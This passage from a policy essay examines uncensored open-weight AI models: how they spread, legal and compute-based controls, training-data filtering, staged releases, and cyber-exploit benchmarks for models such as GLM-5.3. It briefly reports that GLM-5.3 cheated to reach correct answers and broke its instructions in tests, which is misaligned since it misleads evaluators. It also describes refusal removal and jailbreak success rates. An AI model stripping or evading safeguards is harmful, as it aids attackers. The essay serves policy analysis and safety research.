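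Convenience also seems to affect use. New GitHub applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, several months before automated software increased the supply of models. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, which had made these models much easier to install. If that is right, making them harder to install should reduce use. But AI coding tools were improving over the same period, which could have increased new applications of every kind.

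The argument against relying on this control point is that people re-upload removed models. After changing its policy, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that people then uploaded some of them to Hugging Face.

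The figure in the headline equals at most a tenth of the number of deleted models. That is a lot of re-uploading, but most of the deleted models did not turn up in this search. Some may have moved to other sites or private collections, and others may have become hard to find. The people who re-uploaded image models may differ from those who share language models, so the proportion can't be applied directly to language models.

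Other accounts could take over the repackaging. 10a Labs lists a community of about 4,000 members that had made 218 uncensored copies and a three-person automated conversion service that had made 127. Replacements are harder to recognise than exact duplicates because converting a model to another format produces a different file. Wu and colleagues' behavioural profiles might identify some replacements, but a host would have to run each suspected copy.

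Banning a whole account also removes its other models. For the third-largest redistributor, that would mean losing roughly 70 other models for each uncensored one. Hugging Face could avoid most of this damage by removing individual repositories, but it would have to judge each one.

The concentration seems useful for slowing the spread of new models, but not for withdrawing old ones. People also replace the models in their private collections with better ones. If a site delayed each new generation of uncensored derivatives by a few months, the copies in use might be less capable on average than they would otherwise have been, even without a recall. How long such a delay would last is unknown.

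Researchers could take the vanished account's 936 listings from 10a Labs' data and check which models have copies elsewhere and when each copy appeared. Copies from before the disappearance would show how much redundancy already existed, and a burst of new ones afterwards would show how quickly other people replaced the missing models. Comparing these models with similar ones whose redistributor stayed online would help separate replacement from ordinary growth.

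### Registries, resellers and computing providers

Ollama's registry, the catalogue from which it installs models, is separate from Hugging Face, so a model removed from one can remain on the other. The uncensored models most used by application developers spread largely through Ollama, so removing them there might disrupt more new applications than removing a much larger number of obscure models from Hugging Face. Existing installations would keep working because Ollama stores models on the user's computer.

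Commercial resellers have the most complete control over the copies they run. They can add filters, keep logs, close accounts or stop offering a model, but they can't control the copies other people run once the weights are published. The company that commissioned an uncensored model from a hobbyist also let the weights circulate, and other people made 73 repackaged copies. 10a Labs identified 77 GitHub repositories that used either the company's service or that model. Closing the service would disable the applications that depend on it, but not those with their own copy of the model.

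Computing providers matter more as models get larger. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs about 1,400 gigabytes at the same compression. Holding it would take 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed to run it. Few people own such equipment, so most would have to use somebody else's.

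How much a provider can see depends on what it sells. An inference provider, which runs models for customers on its own servers, knows which models it offers and can examine requests. A company that rents out whole machines may know only who is paying and how much computing they use. It can shut down a customer's machine after a complaint but may have no routine way to discover that the customer is running an uncensored model.

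In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley proposes legal obligations for inference providers, partly because nobody can withdraw the weights. He notes that the main weakness of relying on hardware limits is that someone with enough equipment in a permissive country could offer an uncensored model to anyone with an account. Such a service would be difficult to stop from abroad, but its operator, customers and location would make it easier to find than private copies run by the same number of people.

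Control over computing power therefore covers the models that are hardest to run, which are also likely to be among the most capable. It gives little protection against small models, which make up a large share of uncensored models, and it will weaken if developers keep making small models more capable.

### Legal duties of modifiers and hosts

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they trained them. A person who modifies someone else's model may become a provider too. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold, under which modifiers become providers if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification.

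Almost no uncensored derivative comes near that threshold. A standard estimate of training computation is

computation = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Suppose that a developer trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. This took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is about 2.4 × 10²³. Someone who then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one 500,000th of the threshold.

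Refusal ablation and merging can be done without further training, so they fall even further below the threshold. When a modifier doesn't know how much computing the developer used, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of a fixed amount instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, nearly 70,000 times what the fine-tune in the example used.

A threshold based on computing makes some sense as a test of capability, because large gains in capability have usually required a lot of training, but it is a poor way to predict whether a model will refuse requests, because an edit that removes most refusals can take almost no computing. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such edits would also cover many people who make small, harmless adaptations. A rule aimed at safeguards would have to be based on what the modification does.

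Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission was due to gain the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. This power affects developers more than hobbyist modifiers, who remain below the threshold set in the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The guidelines are not binding law, and the Commission can revise the threshold without new legislation, so anyone relying on it should check the current version.

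Modifiers who fall outside the provider rules may still be liable under other laws if they knowingly help someone commit a crime or publish illegal material. But these laws generally require proof of what a person knew or intended, and many modifiers publish under pseudonyms.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company is generally protected from liability for illegal content until it learns of it, and must then act quickly to keep that protection. But a general-purpose model without refusals usually isn't illegal in itself, so a complaint about one may not oblige the host to remove it. In that case, the host decides under its own policy.

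National law can shape that policy directly. ConductAtlas records a clause, apparently aimed at users in Australia, that requires uploaders to take steps to reduce the risk of their content producing child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Like the ban on malicious code, this clause is easier to apply to a model advertised for producing such material than to one that will produce it when asked.

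Governments can also order domestic companies to stop hosting or selling a model, and can prosecute people who keep distributing it. The kind of export order that Commerce used in June is poorly suited to published weights because US export rules exempt software that is already widely available, as Harvard Law Review notes. The AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer could comply by removing its listing and shutting down its service, but it has no technical way to recall copies that other people have downloaded.

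## Deciding what can be fixed before the weights are published

Nobody can recall every copy of a published model, but before publication the developer alone decides what the model learns, how to test it, and whether to publish it. The main response to concerns about losing the ability to correct a model after publication is that developers can use this earlier control to make later correction less necessary. This works only if whatever they build in survives other people's changes and enough developers do it.

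### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are a weak protection partly because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

Their filter searched each document for terms from a list, and more than 90 percent of documents contained too few to be flagged. For the main stage of training, they discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total. For a later stage, one version used a small classifier to keep the flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

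The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on facts relevant to biological threats. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original test, so they removed questions that models could guess and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

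The knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the alternative safeguards withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either. This is an advantage over refusals, which harmless fine-tuning can weaken by accident, as Qi and colleagues found.

How much protection this provides depends on the attacker's resources. The models originally learned from 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the researchers used to try to restore the knowledge. The result suggests that a hobbyist would struggle, but it doesn't show how long the resistance would last against a well-funded group.

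Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could simply read it, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for single facts, but less so for a more capable model that could combine many documents into a plan. None of the safeguards they tried, alone or together, withstood their hardest test.

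Material about dangerous viruses is fairly easy to separate from other text, but material useful for cyberattacks is difficult to filter out because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Dispositions are even harder to filter out, because a filter that judges documents one at a time would miss links chained across documents, like those in Hahm and colleagues' experiments.

### Training a model to resist changes

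In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues tried to protect the model itself instead of filtering its training data. They trained it against simulated attempts at modification so that real attempts would achieve less. O'Brien and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate. They cite two later evaluations in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

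Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal processing of dangerous material becomes scrambled. In tests on unmodified models, it worked about as well as filtering. After fine-tuning it quickly stopped working, even when the fine-tuning text had nothing to do with biology. This is a serious flaw for open-weight models, which many people download to fine-tune. Circuit breaking is still useful alongside filtering, because it makes a model worse at using dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

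Better methods may exist by now. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as possibly promising. His statement is a reason to look for evidence that these strategies work, but he gave no results.

### Testing what others could turn the model into

A developer can also assume that someone will remove the model's refusals and test it without them. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This version performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. It may have slightly raised the biological capabilities available in open-weight models, but it did not advance them substantially. OpenAI cited these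 results as part of its reason for releasing the weights.

This kind of test is useful because it measures something close to the derivatives people will make. But it requires money and expertise, and the developer has to keep the dangerous version secure. It also protects people only if the developer is willing to cancel or change a release because of the result.

Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models is a weak standard over time. Suppose each developer accepts a release that is 5 percent more dangerous than the best model already available. After ten such releases, the available models are 63 percent more dangerous, although no single release increased the danger by much.

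A test also shows only what the testers could achieve at the time. The Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and two months later announced GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on a test of exploiting software flaws. According to Z.ai's page *GLM-5.3*, the two share a base model and every gain came from post-training. Another organisation with Z.ai's skill and resources might have reached a similar result from the public GLM-5.2 weights, so anyone testing GLM-5.2 before release would have had to anticipate that improvement.

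### Z.ai's two-week delay

A staged release gives a few trusted users access before everyone else. They can look for weaknesses in the model and in their own systems while the developer can still change its plans. This delays the full release, and the protection ends when the weights are published.

Z.ai used this approach for GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that selected security partners got access in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai was also selling access to the model before it published the weights. During that period, Z.ai still had the full control over the model that a host has.

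The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. Z.ai's page for the model gives scores on 16 benchmarks but no results from the safety tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model came out "without meaningful safeguards".

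Even without better safeguards, the delay gave partners two weeks to find flaws in their software before attackers had the weights. That is little time to repair the flaws and get users to install the fixes. Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities, and have set no end date for this restriction.

Z.ai could also have limited the danger earlier, during training. Axios reports that the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, and that the model's skill at exploiting them then grew faster than Z.ai expected. The company could have chosen different training tasks, or stopped when the unwanted skill appeared. Filtering the original training text would probably have done less, since the improvement came afterwards.

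The licence also requires any company that sells access to AI models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a safety review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially (Cornelißen describes this condition in detail). Almost everyone else can use, change and resell the model freely. The review could improve safety for customers of the largest cloud companies, but it doesn't cover someone running the model privately.

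The delay didn't apply to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash either. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Zhipu released the model and its weights at the same time.

By early September, Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tunes of GLM-5.3 and counted about 410,000 downloads in a month. Uncensored derivatives followed, including the one that Hugging Face removed in October.

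Official testing has also tended to come too late to affect publication. GLM-5.2's weights had been out for 22 days when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing the model. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after that model's weights came out. Waiting for that assessment would have delayed the GLM-5.3 weights by nearly five weeks instead of two, or by less if CAISI had started earlier.

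### What governments can still control

Governments also have some influence over publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A government can restrict the chips used to train models, access to models on a company's servers, and transfers of unpublished weights. Once the weights are public, the most practical target left is the computing equipment that large models need.

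Past US controls on models have mostly not covered published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that a January 2025 rule, since abandoned, covered some closed models but excluded those with public weights. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first US export control on an AI model, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. Within days, Z.ai had published GLM-5.2, which the order didn't cover. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that Anthropic's 18-day shutdown of the two models helped Chinese open-weight developers.

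The US could require American developers to get a licence before publishing weights. Developers would then have to check who their users are, which Just Security says would destroy the core of open access. The rule would come close to a ban on publishing, and it wouldn't directly bind Chinese developers. Amodei prefers to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This could slow the training of future models, but it wouldn't let the US stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

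Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has not done so. He infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Some observers took his support for open source as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster thinks the balance between openness and control is still undecided.

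He doubts that fear of dissidents will prompt a crackdown, because the authorities already watch the domestic internet closely. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests are a more likely cause. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 11 days after his article, so the model's hacking abilities apparently weren't enough to prompt one.

### Arguments over whether to publish

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models prompted a public argument. An industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), opposed restrictions. Its signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. They acknowledged that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure"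 and leaves a few providers in control of critical technology.

The company that can correct every copy of a model can also break, misuse or withdraw every copy, which is a strong objection to treating central control as safety. People who had downloaded an open-weight model were safe from the kind of interruption Anthropic's customers faced in June.

However, open weights spread the ability to run and modify models more than the ability to train new ones. The effective number of model families among uncensored derivatives is only about five, so a few developers still determine most of what is available for everyone else to run and modify.

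Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He rejects a ban, calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and pointing out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals.

Amodei disagrees with the letter about whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. Amodei fears that biology favours attackers, because a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Both could be right, since a company can fix software much faster than a country can vaccinate its population. That would justify a stricter publication standard for biological abilities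 than for cyber abilities.

Both sides have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to benefit from scrutiny of open models, and reports that critics warn safety rules could entrench the largest firms. Several of the letter's signatories sell the chips or hosting that open models need. OpenAI signed the letter, but in August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

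*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US compete with Chinese open models by making safer ones. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models met safety and performance criteria, and favour those models in its own purchasing. Closed-model companies would sell other American developers the right to train on their models' output. Hedlin argues that the US could then share new safeguards with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

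A safer model would help people who want a reliable assistant, but someone planning an attack would still pick whichever capable model had the weakest protection. Hedlin's plan would do more to prevent deliberate misuse if Chinese developers adopted the same safeguards. Filtering is a good candidate for them to adopt because it takes few resources and appears to leave unrelated abilities intact.

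### How many developers would have to agree

If one developer withholds a model's weights, that may delay public access to its capabilities only briefly. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai published it in June 2026. In July, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 outperformed it on cyber tasks, and Kimi K3's weights were public by mid-August. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, an equally capable open-weight model would still have been available within about two months.

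Restraint by closed-model companies provides somewhat more time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

*Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems. If each of *n* developers independently withholds a dangerous model with probability *q*, the chance that all of them do is *qⁿ*.

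| Number of developers | Each withholds 90% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 7 | 48% | 70% | 93% |
| 15 | 21% | 46% | 86% |

If seven developers each made the careful choice nine times out of ten, at least one would fail to do so about half the time, and the group would fail with it. Adding American and European developers makes the problem harder.

Developers' decisions about whether to publish weights affect one another, which can help or hurt. Once one company publishes, its rivals gain little safety by holding back and may lose customers, much as in Critch's account of competition. But a Chinese government rule could bind all of China's developers at once. An agreement would then need only a few governments, mainly those of the US and China, but also those of other countries with capable developers, such as France. Amodei thinks limited cooperation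 on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too.

The number of developers who must act also depends on the danger. To keep a capability away from people who would misuse it, every developer able to provide it has to withhold it. But the developer of a model family can fix a hidden fault in it before release, whatever other companies do. About 60 percent of modified models are based on Llama or Qwen, so better testing by Meta and Alibaba alone could protect a large share of future derivatives from inherited faults, though not from faults that modifiers introduce.

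## Judging the risk from many separate people misusing the models

Uncensored derivatives could contribute to a catastrophe without having any aims of their own. They would give many people some of the ability to carry out their plans, and eventually one of those people would do something terrible.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom set out the general form of this worry in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need scarce materials and large facilities. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have made one at home, civilisation would probably not have survived, because any large population contains a few people who would use one.

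Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and governments can't reliably solve global problems together. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

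Private copies of uncensored models fit Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition well, since no authority can monitor or withdraw them. But his hypothesis also requires a technology that lets one person or a small group cause destruction on the scale he describes, and the existence of many uncontrolled copies doesn't show that the models are such a technology.

### The unilateralist's curse

"The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016), an earlier paper by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, shows how separate decisions by many people can go wrong even when everyone means well. In its scenario, several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and each acts if they judge it beneficial. Their judgements contain errors, so the person who most overestimates the benefit decides for the whole group.

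For example, suppose that publishing a certain model would do harm, scored as −1, and that each developer's estimate of the score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly estimating the score as positive. With seven equally careful developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 70 percent.

The curse applies better to publishing a model than to committing a crime with one, because a criminal hasn't made an honest mistake about what would benefit everyone. The paper recommends that people in this position defer to what the group would decide. That could work among a few large developers who know each other, but it is hard to imagine among the more than 1,000 accounts that publish uncensored models.

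### What the probability formula can show

Both arguments depend on how small chances add up across many people. If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of causing some event over a given period, then

chance that at least one person causes it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of causing the event, the chance that nobody causes it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With 1,000 users and a one-in-a-thousand chance each, that is about 37 percent, so the chance that somebody causes it is about 63 percent.

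| Chance per user | 1,000 users | 100,000 users | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

In this scenario, *N* counts people, so the models can all be identical. A thousand people who download the same file each have their own grudges and plans, so it matters little that uncensored derivatives come from only about five effective families.

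Sharing a model links the users' chances of success in one way, because a model that can't help with a particular attack can't help any of them. Suppose there is an even chance that the model is useless for the attack, and that otherwise each of 1,000 users has a 2 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The average chance per user is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 43 percent, compared with 63 percent if their chances were independent.

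The main weakness of the calculation is that *p* is usually made up. It is the product of several unknowns, so errors in them multiply. Suppose that 1 user in 100,000 would attempt a mass-casualty attack, that 1 in 100 of these attempts would be feasible only with the model's help, and that 1 in 100 of those would succeed. Then *p* is one in a billion, and a million users produce a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. If each guess is ten times larger, the chance rises to 63 percent. Crime records put some limit on the first guess, but nobody has measured the other two for any derivative.

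The second of these guesses matters most for judging the models, because only the harm they add should count. Someone who would have succeeded with a search engine adds nothing to the risk from AI, even if evidence at trial shows that they used a chatbot.

### Hacking tests of open-weight models

Researchers can at least measure what the models can do, and many of the most detailed public tests concern hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test to estimate that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months.

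The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it used few networks, and none had defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

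A newer estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two estimates use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6 and well below that of the strongest closed models. One of the tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model tries to write a program that exploits each flaw, and the score includes credit for partial progress.

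| Model | Weights | First available | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Public | June 2026 | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Public | July 2026 | 32% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Public | August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026, to selected partners | 57% | CAISI |

Z.ai's testing may produce slightly higher scores than CAISI's, since Z.ai scored GLM-5.2 at 24 percent, but the difference is too small to explain GLM-5.3's lead over the other two open models. In its 17 September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues quote, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

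In Anthropic's results, published on 29 September, GLM-5.3 came even closer to Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts at the Chrome flaws, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. On a second test of 100 tasks from other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent and Mythos Preview on 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero.

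Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it could build such exploits, and a downloadable model nearly matched it within five months. But most attempts by both models failed. The Chrome test also uses flaws that the browser's developers have already fixed, so it mainly measures the danger to people who haven't installed updates.

GLM-5.3 can also find previously unknown flaws. An Anthropic researcher had it examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several such flaws and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Epoch AI reported a similar result against Firefox.

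### Why Kimi K3 looked much less dangerous

A joint US and UK test in July had been more reassuring. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. With their safeguards off, the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 also completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems.

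The article takes the ExploitBench result as a sign that the alarm over open models may exceed the threat. That was a reasonable conclusion about Kimi K3, which made partial progress on many tasks but couldn't finish the attack. It doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, which Anthropic later found could finish some attacks. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview reached the most severe outcome on 21 of the 41 flaws. That figure counts flaws rather than attempts, so it is consistent with 56 successes in 410 attempts.

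High scores also need checking because a model may reach the right answer by cheating, in which case its score may overstate what it could do against a real target. The security company Irregular reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in other tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). An attacker who doesn't care about rules may see this behaviour as an advantage.

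### How much removing refusals adds

These tests measure source models, and CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 without its refusals. A derivative may be somewhat less capable than its source if removing the refusals damages it, or more capable if someone trains it further on hacking tasks.

The original models already help with so much hacking that removing their safeguards may not add much to the risk. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but never refused during ten exploit-building tasks. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that didn't work on protected Claude models. Vonk puts the cost of removing those safeguards altogether at about $1,200, which would hardly deter an organised criminal group.

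Most of the added danger from GLM-5.3 therefore comes from Z.ai's decision to publish a capable model with weak safeguards, and less comes from the hobbyists who later made uncensored versions. Hobbyists would add more danger if a developer published an equally capable model whose refusals worked well until someone removed them.

Biology would matter more than hacking for a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale, but there is less evidence about it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct. A confident wrong answer could waste an attacker's time, so these results are weak evidence about whether the model would help someone cause an epidemic.

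### Whether people use the most capable models

The models that people modify most are far smaller than the ones in these tests. About 41 percent of the entries in 10a Labs' data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Even heavily compressed, GLM-5.3 needs about 377 gigabytes of memory, which takes five 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. All of its parameters have to be in memory, even though it uses only 40 billion of them for each token it produces.

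Many people can run a small derivative model at home, but each has a low chance of doing serious harm with it. Far fewer can run the strongest models privately, and each of them has a higher chance. Multiplying the number of people who can run small derivatives by the ability of the strongest models would greatly overstate the risk.

Cheap paid hosting narrows the gap. Z.ai's prices for GLM-5.3 start at $1.40 per million input tokens. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Anthropic models that matched GLM-5.2. 10a Labs found one company selling access to an uncensored 24-billion-parameter model for 20 cents per million input tokens.

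Buying access to a model on someone else's machines means giving up some privacy, which matters to anyone planning a crime. A criminal group with a few hundred thousand dollars could keep its privacy by buying or renting its own machines. A lone attacker with a laptop usually has to choose between a weak private model and a strong one on a machine that someone else can monitor.

### Applications built on uncensored models

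The software people have built on uncensored models gives some idea of what they want the models for. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 44,705 candidates, which it narrowed to 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Of these, 37 percent were general chatbots, 16 percent were security tools and 16 percent were document-processing programs. Another 92 applications were for sexual roleplay or stories.

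The sorting classed 411 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious and the other 75 percent as ambiguous, because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The sorting had no category for plainly harmless applications, so the data can't show how many there were.

The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. 10a Labs counted 257 security tools and 9 dedicated malware generators. Even if all 266 were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 malicious applications would belong to neither group. As with 10a Labs' count of models, nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the 25 percent figure is a rough estimate.

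These applications illustrate how people supply the aims. One line of uncensored models powers 499 of them, or 30 percent, including chatbots, coding assistants and a set of offensive hacking tools by a single author. 10a Labs points out that the hacking tools contain no new model. Their purpose comes from the software and instructions around a general-purpose derivative that other people use for conversation.

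Publishing an application does not prove that anyone uses it. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, or roughly seven each. More than a third of the stars went to 109 applications built on one maker's models. Many of the other applications are probably personal projects with few users, although the developers of a successful criminal tool would have good reason not to advertise it on GitHub.

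### Recorded misuse

Tech Against Terrorism's test of 27 models comes closer to measuring the harm that AI adds. Its graders compared the models' answers with what a competent person could find by searching the internet for a similar length of time. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond that. Fifteen models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information, and nine of them gave accurate, usable information.

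Safety training had been deliberately removed from only two of the 27 models, so most of this help came from ordinary models. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of those about planning and avoiding detection, so removing refusals makes a larger difference to requests about explosives. Compliance also ranged from 17 to 42 percent depending on the reason the user gave.

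The organisation also keeps a record of real cases, which lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI was used as an operational assistant. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. They show that violent people do turn to AI for help. But any of these deaths might have happened without the AI, and the totals don't separate uncensored derivatives from ordinary chatbots.

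Cybercrime records have a similar gap. The security researcher Joshua Saxe points to Anthropic's reports on an extortion scheme and an espionage campaign in which AI agents did much of the hacking. The attackers in both cases used Claude, a closed model, and Anthropic could document the attacks because it monitored the service. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects open models to help criminals with many parts of an attack and to free them from that monitoring.

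If he is right, the public record will undercount crimes that involve derivatives. Police might find a model on a seized computer, but a hacked company usually can't tell which model the attacker ran. The scarcity of recorded cases is therefore only weak evidence that such crimes are rare, though it doesn't suggest that they are common.

### Lambert's objection

On 6 October 2026, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the warnings about open models looked wrong. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, continuing an existing trend at a faster pace.

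Lambert treats the warnings as a prediction that events can prove wrong. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. Checking such a claim against what happens is fair, and better than arguing from an invented value of *p*.

How much we can learn from seeing no serious attacks depends on the prediction being tested. Lambert's post appeared 39 days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If serious attacks occur at random at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none in that time can be calculated from that rate.

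| Rate of serious attacks publicly traced to the model | Expected number in 39 days | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| One a week | 5.6 | 0.4% |
| One a month | 1.3 | 28% |
| One a year | 0.1 | 90% |
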